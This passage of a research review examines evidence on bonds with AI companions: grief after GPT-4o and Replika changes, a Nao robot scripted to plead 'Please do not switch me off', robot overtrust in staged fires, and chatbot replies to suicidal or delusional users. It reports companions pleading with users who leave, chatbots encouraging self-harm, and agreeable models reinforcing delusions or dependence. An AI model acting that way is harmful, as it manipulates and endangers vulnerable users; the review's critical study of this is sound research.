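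Customers also complain when a company ruins a product they merely like, so the rise in negative posts isn't enough to show grief. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), the same researchers therefore asked Replika users to imagine losing various things. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their companion as by losing a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. But they expected to mourn the companion more than any of these, and the only loss they expected to mourn more was a pet's. Although the losses were imaginary, the difference between disappointment and mourning suggests that users weren't just annoyed customers.

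Users of Soulmate, another companion app, lost their companions when it closed in 2023. Scientific American reports that the communication researcher Jaime Banks recruited dozens of these users through an online forum, and that they described deep grief. Banks had no comparison group, and users who were not very upset and switched to another app were less likely to be on the forum.

An analysis of the protest against the loss of GPT-4o has the same problem, because it drew its posts from a hashtag, #Keep4o, used by people who wanted the model back. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes the analysis, which covered 1,482 posts in which users mourned GPT-4o much as people mourn a dead friend. The second half of the Reddit study covers the same event, so the two analyses aren't evidence from separate changes.

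After the protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model for good on 13 February. Researchers could use this sequence for a stronger test. If the same people's distress rose when the model was first withdrawn, fell when it came back and rose again when it was retired, it would be hard to attribute the changes to anything else.

*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that some users try to preserve a companion's character by giving the model standing instructions or moving the companion to another company's AI. The first company's logs would record such a move as a customer leaving, though the user may feel that the relationship has continued. Other users have no chance to preserve their companion. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, report that users get no closure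 when a companion ends, and that no platform has deliberately designed an ending for them.

Users can grieve for a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30. Many were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine might therefore do little to prevent grief.

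### How common the grief is

A single sincere post is enough to show that somebody has a strong bond with a companion. Thousands of posts still can't show what share of users have one, because the posts leave out everyone who said nothing:

Share who grieve = users who grieve ÷ all users who lost the companion

Forum posts give only a rough idea of how many users were upset. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users before GPT-5 came out, so even if a different person wrote each of the 1,482 #Keep4o posts, they would be fewer than four in every million users. The share who were upset is surely higher, since most people who are upset about a chatbot don't campaign for it, but we can't tell from the posts how much higher.

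Changes in the share of negative posts are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Suppose a forum has 100 posts a month, 13 of them negative and each by a different person. If those 13 people write four negative posts each the next month and everyone else posts as before, 52 of 139 posts will be negative, or 37%. That is almost exactly the rise on the Replika forums, even though no more users are unhappy than before. The real rise almost certainly included newly unhappy people, but counting authors would be more informative than counting posts.

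De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that people who post on Reddit are probably more extreme than average and may have fewer offline friends. Dedicated surveys could give a better estimate of how users react when a companion changes. Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters, and pollsters could ask these users how they felt after the last big update.

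The best evidence about ordinary users suggests that distress is not widespread. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, and they were still less lonely than the control group two weeks after they started using it again. But 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and all of them knew that they would get it back, so the result is weak evidence about how someone would react to losing a partner of two years on Replika.

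Companies often release updates to some users before others. If they chose the order at random, a short survey would show how many people the update distressed and for how long.

### Attachment, addiction or something milder

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. De Freitas argues they are attachments in the technical sense. Attachment theory began as an account of how infants bond with their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. It predicts that people under stress seek out particular figures for safety and comfort. De Freitas says bonds with companions show all four usual signs of attachment.

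| Sign of attachment | What it means | Evidence De Freitas cites | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity maintenance | Wanting to stay close | Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone but a family member | Covers only people who still use the app |
| Separation distress | Suffering when the figure is gone | Reactions to updates, and expected mourning | Relies on forum posts and imagined losses |
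| Safe haven | Turning to the figure for comfort | People feel less lonely after a chat | Relief also appears after fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot |
| Secure base | Gaining confidence to face the rest of life | Students who used a well-being companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university | The control group got nothing, so any supportive app might do the same |

De Freitas accepts that the evidence for the last sign is the most tentative. The evidence for a safe haven may be no stronger, because if strangers get the same relief, the relief doesn't depend on a bond.

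De Freitas goes further and calls companions "hyper" attachment targets. Unlike a celebrity or a treasured object, a companion replies, seems to empathise, is always available and rarely criticises, so it should draw unusually strong attachment. The survey of expected mourning supports this when companions are compared with other technologies. The evidence is weaker when they are compared with people and pets, since Replika users felt closer to a family member than to their companion and expected to mourn a pet more. ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship.

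He also claims that companions trigger the urge to give care as well as the need to receive it. A companion that pleads when its user says goodbye seems to need looking after, so leaving feels like abandoning someone in need as well as losing a source of comfort. If he is right, making people more attached to a chatbot in an experiment should make them stay longer when it acts distressed. Responsibility and guilt should also help explain why some users see less of other people, even after accounting for how much comfort users get from the companion. No experiment has tested either prediction. In the farewell experiments, guilt did not explain people's behavior, but they had known the chatbot for only minutes.

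In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, Dolan (2026) describes a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but find that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement.

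Researchers disagree partly about how to interpret the same answers. Hwang and colleagues asked people how restless they would feel without their companion, using questions adapted from a Facebook addiction scale that treats such restlessness as withdrawal. De Freitas would consider it separation distress, a normal part of any close bond. A person who misses a companion could therefore score as attached, addicted or both, and more surveys of this kind won't settle which interpretation is right.

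To show attachment, researchers would need evidence that users bond with a particular companion and turn to it to cope with stress. They could give users a mildly stressful task and test whether a few minutes with their own companion calms them more than the same time with an equally capable chatbot they haven't used before. They could also offer a replacement to a randomly selected group of users during a planned break from their companion. If the replacement works just as well, users probably miss the service more than the character.

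To show addiction rather than attachment alone, clinicians would have to find people who repeatedly try and fail to cut down, and who keep using the companion while it damages their work, health or relationships. Grief after a shutdown isn't enough, since people also grieve for friends and pets. A lack of good evidence for attachment isn't evidence against it, so sceptics would need well-designed tests among long-term users that could have found signs of attachment but didn't.

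### Why the Mitsuku result is a poor guide to companion users

Some users form strong bonds with deployed companions, and losing the companion causes some of them distress. Other explanations for the distress are unlikely because it came just after changes that users didn't choose. The distress is real whether or not the bonds meet the technical definition of attachment, though that question matters for theory and perhaps for treatment.

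The decline seen with Mitsuku holds only in part. Enjoyment also fades with modern chatbots, and many people who try a companion probably drift away. But in the British trial, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell, and some long-term users clearly become more attached. The results probably differ mainly because Mitsuku could barely hold a conversation. Its participants also hadn't wanted a companion and may have spent as little as 35 minutes with it in total, so they were unlikely to bond deeply even with a better chatbot.

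There is no good estimate of how many users grieve when a companion changes, or how severely. Experiments with new chatbots probably understate how strong the strongest bonds are, while forum posts overstate how common such bonds are. Study Bot's lower ratings for irreplaceability suggest the first problem. Severe grief probably affects a small minority of ChatGPT users and a larger share of people on apps built for romance.

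## Robots that plead and robots that people obey

Some companion apps plead with users who try to leave, and a 2018 experiment tested a similar plea from a robot. In a 2016 experiment, people followed a faulty robot during a staged fire. Both studies are among the best known on how people respond to robots, but they relied mostly on students, and nobody seems to have repeated either with people who own a robot.

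### A robot that asks people not to switch it off

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) analysed the behaviour of 85 people, all but three of them students. Most of the students were on technical courses, and the average age was 23. Each person spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden researcher chose Nao's replies from a script. Nao joked and told stories about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others.

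The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that participants could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao said to 43 of them, "Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared of staying in the dark. Thirteen of the 43 (30%) left it on, compared with one of the 42 (2%) who heard no plea. The plea clearly had an effect, but the sample was small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 42 percentage points.

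The experimenter had only offered participants the option of switching Nao off, so those who left it on weren't disobeying anyone. Participants rated whether the experimenter's announcement was a request or a free choice, and the average was almost exactly in the middle. Of the 14 who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three mentioned that the choice was theirs, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. Some gave more than one reason.

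The table shows how long the others waited before they first tried to switch Nao off, counted from the end of the announcement or the plea.

| Nao's manner beforehand | With a plea | Without a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Joking and personal | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Task only | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues predicted that people would hesitate longest after a friendly conversation, but they hesitated longest after a businesslike one. The researchers suggest that a sudden emotional outburst from a machine-like robot confused people. That may be right, but that group had only about 15 people and their times varied enormously, so a few very slow participants could account for the result. Nao's manner made no clear difference to whether people left it on.

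Participants also lost nothing by leaving the robot on. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which a researcher urged people to give a robot stronger and stronger electric shocks. Many were uncomfortable, but all of them went up to the maximum, compared with 40% of participants in the equivalent study with a human victim. Sympathy for a robot may therefore affect people's choices mainly when nobody is urging them to ignore it.

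Owners' reactions to Nao's plea are hard to predict. The plea delayed only participants who didn't have a strongly negative view of robots, and people who buy a robot presumably like them, so it could affect owners more. But an owner who heard the same plea every night would probably start to ignore it.

### Following a robot during a staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would trust a robot that had just made mistakes. Twenty-six volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. It took 13 there efficiently, but led the other 13 into the wrong room and drove in circles before it found the right one. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), most volunteers were college students, and a hidden researcher controlled the robot.

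While the volunteers completed a survey and read a magazine article, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. All 26 followed its directions, including the 13 who had seen it fail. The result for those 13 isn't a fluke of a small sample, because the true rate of following the robot after seeing it fail is probably at least 79%.

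Robinette and colleagues then tried more obvious failures with another 16 people. In one version, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room with no visible exit. Most of them still didn't leave the way they had come in, though six people are too few to give a useful rate.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure in the emergency. *The Development of Overtrust* offers a related explanation, that people who feel in danger may hand responsibility to a robot. But the participants may have trusted the researchers more than the robot. They knew they were in a study, and a university is unlikely to direct its volunteers into a real fire. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in the slides for *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that participants gave the experiment low scores for realism. That makes real fear a less convincing explanation,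 although participants reported being confused, and few noticed the exit sign.

Researchers could test whether the robot mattered by giving another group the same directions with a plain arrow on a stand. If everyone followed the arrow too, the original result would mostly show that volunteers do what they think the researchers want.

Wagner himself has warned against applying laboratory results to real emergencies. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) also reports how often remote participants followed a robot in a virtual emergency. In some versions, one robot led them all the way out, and in others, a series of robots pointed the way.

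| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistakes, a crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

The robot in the smoke-filled hallway also pointed, yet everyone followed it. The virtual and physical experiments differ in too many ways to show why people obeyed the physical robot so much more often. Wagner's group had found little difference between virtual and physical robots when it tested whether people understood the robots' directions. Understanding seems to transfer between settings much better than obedience does.

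The crowd matters because real evacuations usually involve other people, while the volunteers in the smoke experiment faced the robot alone. Wagner cites another team's staged evacuation in which a physical robot influenced only about 12% of the evacuees. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes more surprise alarms with nearly 70 people. It also describes a plan to plant actors who ignore the robot, which would be a fairer test.

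The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a study by Serena Booth and colleagues, which Wagner summarises in the slides. A robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students didn't know they were in an experiment, so they couldn't have been relying on an experimenter to keep them safe. About 80% opened the door when the robot had an excuse for going in, even though the university had recently warned students about security. Fifteen people later said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. The study shows that people sometimes trust robots too much in ordinary life, though holding a door is a smaller decision than choosing an escape route.

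### Do people treat computers as social beings?

Horstmann and colleagues based their experiment on an idea from the 1990s called "computers are social actors". Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others argued that people automatically apply social rules to machines that give social cues, such as praise or conversation, even when they know the machines have no feelings. On this view, people evolved the habit because anything that behaved socially was alive for most of human history, and their brains haven't had time to adapt.

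One of the founding experiments, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer tutored participants, tested them and praised its own performance. Participants then rated it, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. They gave higher ratings on the same machine, much as people tend to be kinder when someone asks for feedback face to face. The difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology, but each group had only ten people.

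Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people recruited at a Dutch university and found no difference, with an average rating of 5.7 out of 10 in both groups. The replication was large enough to rule out anything close to the original effect, but it could have missed an effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for word processing and email, so a computer that praised itself was strange to them. As people get used to a technology, they may stop responding to it socially. Novelty could affect an experiment with a new robot in the same way. Participants are very attentive, don't know what the robot can do and have no habits for dealing with it, so they treat it as they would a person. Heyselaar cites studies in which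 children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every case. Heyselaar lists a text chatbot from 2003 among the familiar technologies that failed to produce social responses, but few people had used a chatbot by then. The 1994 result may also have been exaggerated or a fluke, which would have left less of an effect to wear off. And some of the Dutch participants may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two were connected. To test novelty directly, researchers would have to follow the same people as they get used to a machine.

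A desktop computer that avoids the word "I" is also very different from a companion that asks about your day. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will keep responding socially to language models, because the models are still new and give stronger social cues. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study of customer service chatbots, found that a conversational style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original study. Novelty may explain some of the early enjoyment of a companion but not attachment, since enjoyment and attachment moved in opposite directions in the British trial of warm and cold chatbots.

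The most useful test compares how people respond to machines and to humans who behave the same way. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) combined 146 such studies. People were less generous and helpful towards machines than towards humans (by 0.65 standard deviations) and showed machines less moral concern (by 0.38). But they trusted machines about as much as humans, in both questionnaires and behaviour.

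These results suggest that the two robot experiments may not predict everyday behaviour equally well. The plea depended on moral concern, which people show less of towards machines than towards other humans, whereas the evacuation depended on trust, which people place in machines almost as much as in humans. However, the estimates for generosity and moral concern come from only nine and eight studies respectively. The search for studies also ended in February 2024, so few of the machines would have used modern language models.

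### Robots in homes and care homes

The novelty of having a robot at home soon wears off. Maartje de Graaf, Somaya Ben Allouch and Jan van Dijk put 70 robots in people's homes for six months and asked why some people refused to use them or gave up. They concluded in 2017 that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use at first, but must also be useful for people to keep using it. Losing users over time is a less dramatic problem than overtrust, and a ten-minute experiment can't detect it.

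Studies of home robots that run on language models are still short. *ELLA* (2026) tested a storytelling robot that helps young children learn words. The robot stayed with each family for eight days, and the researchers didn't compare it with another way of teaching. *Introducing M* (2026), which describes the hardware, reports ten homes and 14 hours of recorded interaction, or only about ten minutes per home per day. The advantage of other robot tutors had shrunk after three weeks, which is much longer than these eight days.

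*Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) found that children often gave fuller answers to a robot than to their parents. The researchers worry that such a robot could take over conversations that parents would otherwise have with them. The children might have talked more because the robot was new, and the study doesn't show whether they would still answer as fully a year later. The researchers also checked the conversations every night, which few parents are likely to do.

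The strongest evidence on a deployed robot comes from Paro, the robot seal. In a publicly funded trial published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes offered residents fifteen minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks. Others offered the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest continued usual care. Residents talked to and looked at the working seal more than the switched-off one. In video observations, residents offered the working seal also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care, but the groups did not differ on a standard agitation scale.

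Paro did better than the switched-off seal only on engagement. Without that comparison, the researchers might have credited the robotics with benefits that came from holding something soft or from having a visitor bring it. Few studies of companion apps have a control this good. The trial also shows that people can engage more with a machine without being clearly better off.

The evidence for ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people, is much weaker. The New York State Office for the Aging began distributing it in 2022 with its maker, Intuition Robotics, and the following year announced a 95% reduction in loneliness. This probably means that 95% of users said it helped, not that their loneliness fell by 95%. The figure comes from the organisations running the programme, which had no randomised comparison group. The agency also reported more than 30 interactions per user per day, but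 ElliQ often starts them. Users may well benefit, and a trial that gave some applicants the robot a few months later than others could show by how much.

Moxie, a $799 robot sold as a friend for children, offers the closest real parallel to switching off a robot that someone likes. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working because they relied on its servers. Parents posted videos of children crying at the news. Embodied later released software to help owners keep their robots running.

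Like forum posts about chatbot closures, the videos show that some children were upset but not how many. Nobody compared the reaction with how children respond to losing a favourite toy. Moxie's owners had no decision to make, so their distress doesn't show whether a plea from the robot would have stopped them from switching it off.

### From robots to text companions

Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that a robot's body doesn't always make its pleas and instructions more powerful than text on a screen. People rated machines as less competent than equally capable humans, and the gap was larger for machines with physical bodies than for virtual ones. People also saw machines as much less capable of intentional action than humans when they met face to face, but the difference was smaller and unclear when they communicated through a computer. A likely reason is that a robot looks and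 moves like a machine, while text from a chatbot can look like text from a person.

Other differences could make a text companion's plea weaker or stronger than Nao's. Switching off Nao meant pressing a button on its body, but a person can leave a text companion by putting down a phone. The companion is still there the next day, so leaving it feels less final, which should weaken its plea. However, participants had known Nao for ten minutes, and a companion app may have months of private conversations to draw on, which could strengthen its plea.

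The evacuation result is even harder to apply, because a text companion can't point to an exit, and users rarely have to follow its advice within seconds, so they usually have time to check it or ask someone else. Booth's secure door study is a better comparison, because people had doubts about the robot and still did what it asked. Researchers could test this with companion users by having the app make a small, harmless request that it has no good reason to make, such as for access to their contacts, and recording how many agree.

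## Suicidal thoughts, delusions and the users that experiments exclude

The worst harms people fear from AI companions, such as suicide and delusion, would mostly affect people whom researchers exclude from experiments. User surveys can reach some of these people. In the best-known survey, about 3% of students who used Replika said it had stopped them from attempting suicide.

### Students who credited Replika with saving their lives

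Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students in late 2021 for *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. All were adults who had used Replika for more than a month. The researchers emailed people from a list of the app's users and gave each participant a $20 gift card for a survey that took 40 to 60 minutes.

Maples and colleagues gave Replika users standard questionnaires on loneliness and social support, and asked 13 open questions about their lives and what Replika did for them. They list no questionnaire on suicide, but thirty participants brought up suicide themselves and said Replika had stopped them from attempting it.

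Other participants may have had the same experience without mentioning it, so 3% could be too low. But Maples and colleagues don't report how many participants had ever been suicidal, so the survey can't show what share of people at risk felt helped. The researchers also treated benefits and harms unevenly. They sorted people's answers into four outcomes, all benefits, and reported complaints separately as a few isolated comments.

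The survey also could not include users who had died. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app talks 30 people out of a suicide attempt and pushes five others into a fatal one. A later survey could include the 30 people the app helped but not the five who died. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend.

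The 30 students can't know what they would have done without Replika, either. If Replika did save them, the companionship may not have been the reason. At the time, it referred anyone who used certain words about depression, suicide or abuse to a crisis line, and it drew on scripts by clinical psychologists. The students' accounts are a good reason to run a trial, but they don't show that companions prevent suicide.

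Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz published a critique in the same journal in November 2025. According to SOCKS's *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*, they objected that the study left out how Replika's maker had marketed the app and how people used it. Many users came for romance or sex and may respond to a chatbot differently from students in general. Maples and colleagues replied that marketing, particularly after the survey, can't show who the users were in 2021, and that 37% of their participants were women. In *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), on their blog The Luddite, the critics reproduce this reply and argue that Maples should have declared her role as head of an AI tutoring company. She says the company has no financial connection to the research.

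How participants were invited seems more important than either dispute. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* reports that a Replika user posted an invitation from the company to join "an amazing study about humans and artificial intelligence". Satisfied customers are probably more likely to accept such an invitation. On the same forum, 404 Media found screenshots of Replika companions encouraging suicide. The app may well have helped some people and endangered others, and a survey like this can't show which was more common.

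### Why experiments miss the worst outcomes

Researchers often exclude vulnerable people from experiments for ethical reasons. Sabour and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with a current mental illness. Most experiments also exclude minors, although nearly two in three American teens and tweens use chatbots, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

Even an experiment that excluded nobody would usually be too small. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If researchers drew 200 people at random from those users, the chance of including nobody with such signs that week would be:

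(1 − 0.0015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74, or 74%

A study would need about 2,000 people for a 95% chance of including at least one person who shows these signs. A longer study would include more, but how many more depends on whether the same people show the signs every week. If different people showed them each week, a four-week study of 200 would have only a 30% chance of including none.

One person isn't enough to measure an effect. If a safer chatbot cut the weekly rate by a third, from 0.15% to 0.10%, an experiment would need about 78,000 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. The French loneliness trial, which is very large for this field, had 12,365 people in total. If they resembled ChatGPT's users, about 19 of them would have shown such signs in a given week.

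An ordinary experiment that finds no severe harm therefore provides almost no reassurance. An experiment with 200 healthy adults would probably produce the same results whether the chatbot was harmless or very dangerous to suicidal people.

### What 0.15% of users means

OpenAI published rates for three kinds of warning sign in October 2025 and doesn't seem to have updated them since. Its weekly users have grown from more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), to more than a billion, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026). The last column below applies the 2025 rates to a billion users.

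| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Among a billion users, many would be suicidal in any week even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

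OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a lot when cases are so rare. It accepts some false alarms in order to catch more of the true cases. The share of users that a system flags depends on both kinds of error:

Flagged share = true share × share of true cases caught + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

OpenAI gives no error rates with its estimates, so the ones here are invented. If the system caught 80% of true cases and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users, a flagged share of 0.15% would mean a true share of about 0.06%. If it caught half of the true cases and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other users, the true share would be about 0.28%. Unless OpenAI has already corrected for these errors, the two examples give a range of roughly 600,000 to 2.8 million people per billion. It is safer to treat the rate as roughly one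 in 1,000 than to rely on the exact figure.

### How chatbots reply to people in crisis

Researchers have tested many products by sending them messages that a person in crisis might write. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 commercially available chatbots and found that none gave an adequate response. The reviewers also discuss a more promising tool, and they attribute the difference to its being designed with clinical intent rather than to the underlying technology. Like the farewell audit, in which GPT-4o played the user, these tests can show that a product sometimes fails, but not how often it fails real users.

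Forum posts provide some evidence from actual users. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an analysis of posts about Replika that found encouragement of self-harm, among other harms. Such posts can't show how common these harms are either.

OpenAI's account of its October 2025 update allows a rare comparison between tests and real use. The company ran automated tests of the new version of GPT-5 on difficult conversations, estimated the change in recent real conversations, and had clinicians compare the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o. The table shows how much less often the new model gave unsatisfactory replies. The figures for the automated test are calculated from OpenAI's published pass rates.

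| Subject | Automated test | Real use | Clinicians' ratings (compared with GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The model improved by all three measures, in real use as well as in the test. For suicide, the improvement was similar in both. For the other two subjects it was larger in the test, possibly because OpenAI used the same definitions of a good reply to train the model and to grade it. The clinicians' figures are lower partly because they used a different model as the baseline. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about what makes a good reply.

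### Logs of delusional conversations

Flattery is the main suspected cause of delusions that grow during conversations with a chatbot. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which a constantly agreeable chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. It also describes a 2025 test by Hua, who had the AI model Grok play nine people with psychotic delusions in conversations with eleven other models. Neither the mathematical model nor the test involved a real person who was losing touch with reality.

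Moore and colleagues studied real users' chat logs, the same logs in which romantic language was linked to longer conversations. Because the researchers sought out logs with delusional spirals, the study can show how such conversations develop but not how many users have them. It also can't show what started the delusions. A person in the early stages of psychosis may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness, and the chatbot's agreement may then make the illness worse.

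The best available figures on frequency come from companies. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, and Anthropic found severe potential for distorting beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations. The similarity is a coincidence, because the companies counted different things. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms, however well ChatGPT replied, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude might have reinforced something false, whether or not the user was ill. Nobody has measured the share of users whom a chatbot made delusional.

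### Teenagers

The evidence on teenagers comes from surveys, company figures, product tests and forum posts, and the results are hard to reconcile. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Just over 60% of the sample used chatbots, so if the 14.7% refers to everyone surveyed, nearly a quarter of users reported this.

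That figure seems too high to reflect only serious encouragement in a real crisis. Some teenagers may have been thinking of a villain in a role-play or a reply they provoked as a joke. But company logs don't disprove the figure, because OpenAI's rates cover a single week and count what users reveal, not what the chatbot encourages. Researchers could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking teenagers to show them the conversation.

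OpenAI's first report on teenage users is more reassuring. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and less than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). But the average is a poor guide to the heaviest users, who are the main concern.

On the day that report came out, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a test of ChatGPT's new teen mode. Testers reported discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which cites Reuters. Common Sense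 Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

If so, a test with new accounts understates how well the alerts work for established users. The test may still be accurate for a teenager who confides in ChatGPT the night they sign up, and who also needs the alert.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on the largest collection of young people's own accounts, taken from Reddit. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 forums. They scored each post on key terms, with extra points for combinations such as attachment and distress, and kept those that scored high enough. They then used GPT-4o-mini to identify posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, based on clues such as mentions of parents, teachers and exams. The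 final set had 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts.

In an evaluation of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's "teenage" labels were correct, but it missed 26% of the teenage posts. Nobody verified the writers' ages. Teenagers who never mention school or family would be the easiest to miss, and they may differ in other ways from those the model finds.

The posts describe comfort, practice for real relationships and a place to explore identity, but also lost friendships, trouble at school and difficulty stopping. Knowing that the companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt or grief. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for signs of attachment and overuse, so their collection can't show how common these problems are. The posters, who appear to be teenagers, report many of the same experiences as adult users.

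### Simulated users in place of vulnerable people

Researchers can test a chatbot on a suicidal or dependent user without risk to anyone by having another AI model play that user. In a recent example, CoMPASS, Singh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 play four adults: a student, a married writer, a lawyer with children and a recently widowed retiree. Each began with an ordinary topic, such as homework. In the control condition, the conversation stayed ordinary. In the others, the simulated user increasingly treated the chatbot like a person, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three.

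They ran 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight models that were free to use in April 2026. Two other AI judges scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the bond). One of the judges was the same version of Claude that played the users.

The two judges ranked the eight models in almost the same order, with Anthropic's two models encouraging the bond least and xAI's and Google's encouraging it most. The second judge was an OpenAI model, so bias in the Claude judge towards Anthropic's models is unlikely to explain the order. But the most encouraging model scored 7.1 times as high as the least encouraging one with the first judge, and 2.4 times as high with the second. The judges' scores also led to different conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons between an escalating user and the control. In seven of those 10, pressure from the user raised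 one judge's score and lowered the other's.

The judges disagreed mostly at the bottom of the scale. The first gave 52% of replies a zero, while the second gave only 9% a zero and usually chose 1. A company could therefore look much safer or barely different depending on which judge scored its replies. Singh and colleagues sensibly treat the ranking as their main finding.

Singh and colleagues think their scores probably understate the problem, because real relationships develop over months and the test conversations ended within 12 exchanges. That is plausible for models that give way gradually. But the simulated users were told to keep escalating after the chatbot resisted, and most real users never do that. CoMPASS is a stress test, so its scores can't be treated as rates of harm in everyday use. They also left out minors, partly because an assistant ought to respond differently to a child,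 which would have complicated the scoring.

Two AI judges can agree with each other but judge differently from people. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies provide the strongest evidence on whether simulated users resemble real ones. In those studies, manipulative tactics appeared about twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones. Researchers could check CoMPASS in the same way by applying its scoring to conversations donated by real users and comparing the simulated widower's messages with those of a real widower.

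### Detecting over-reliance in real chats

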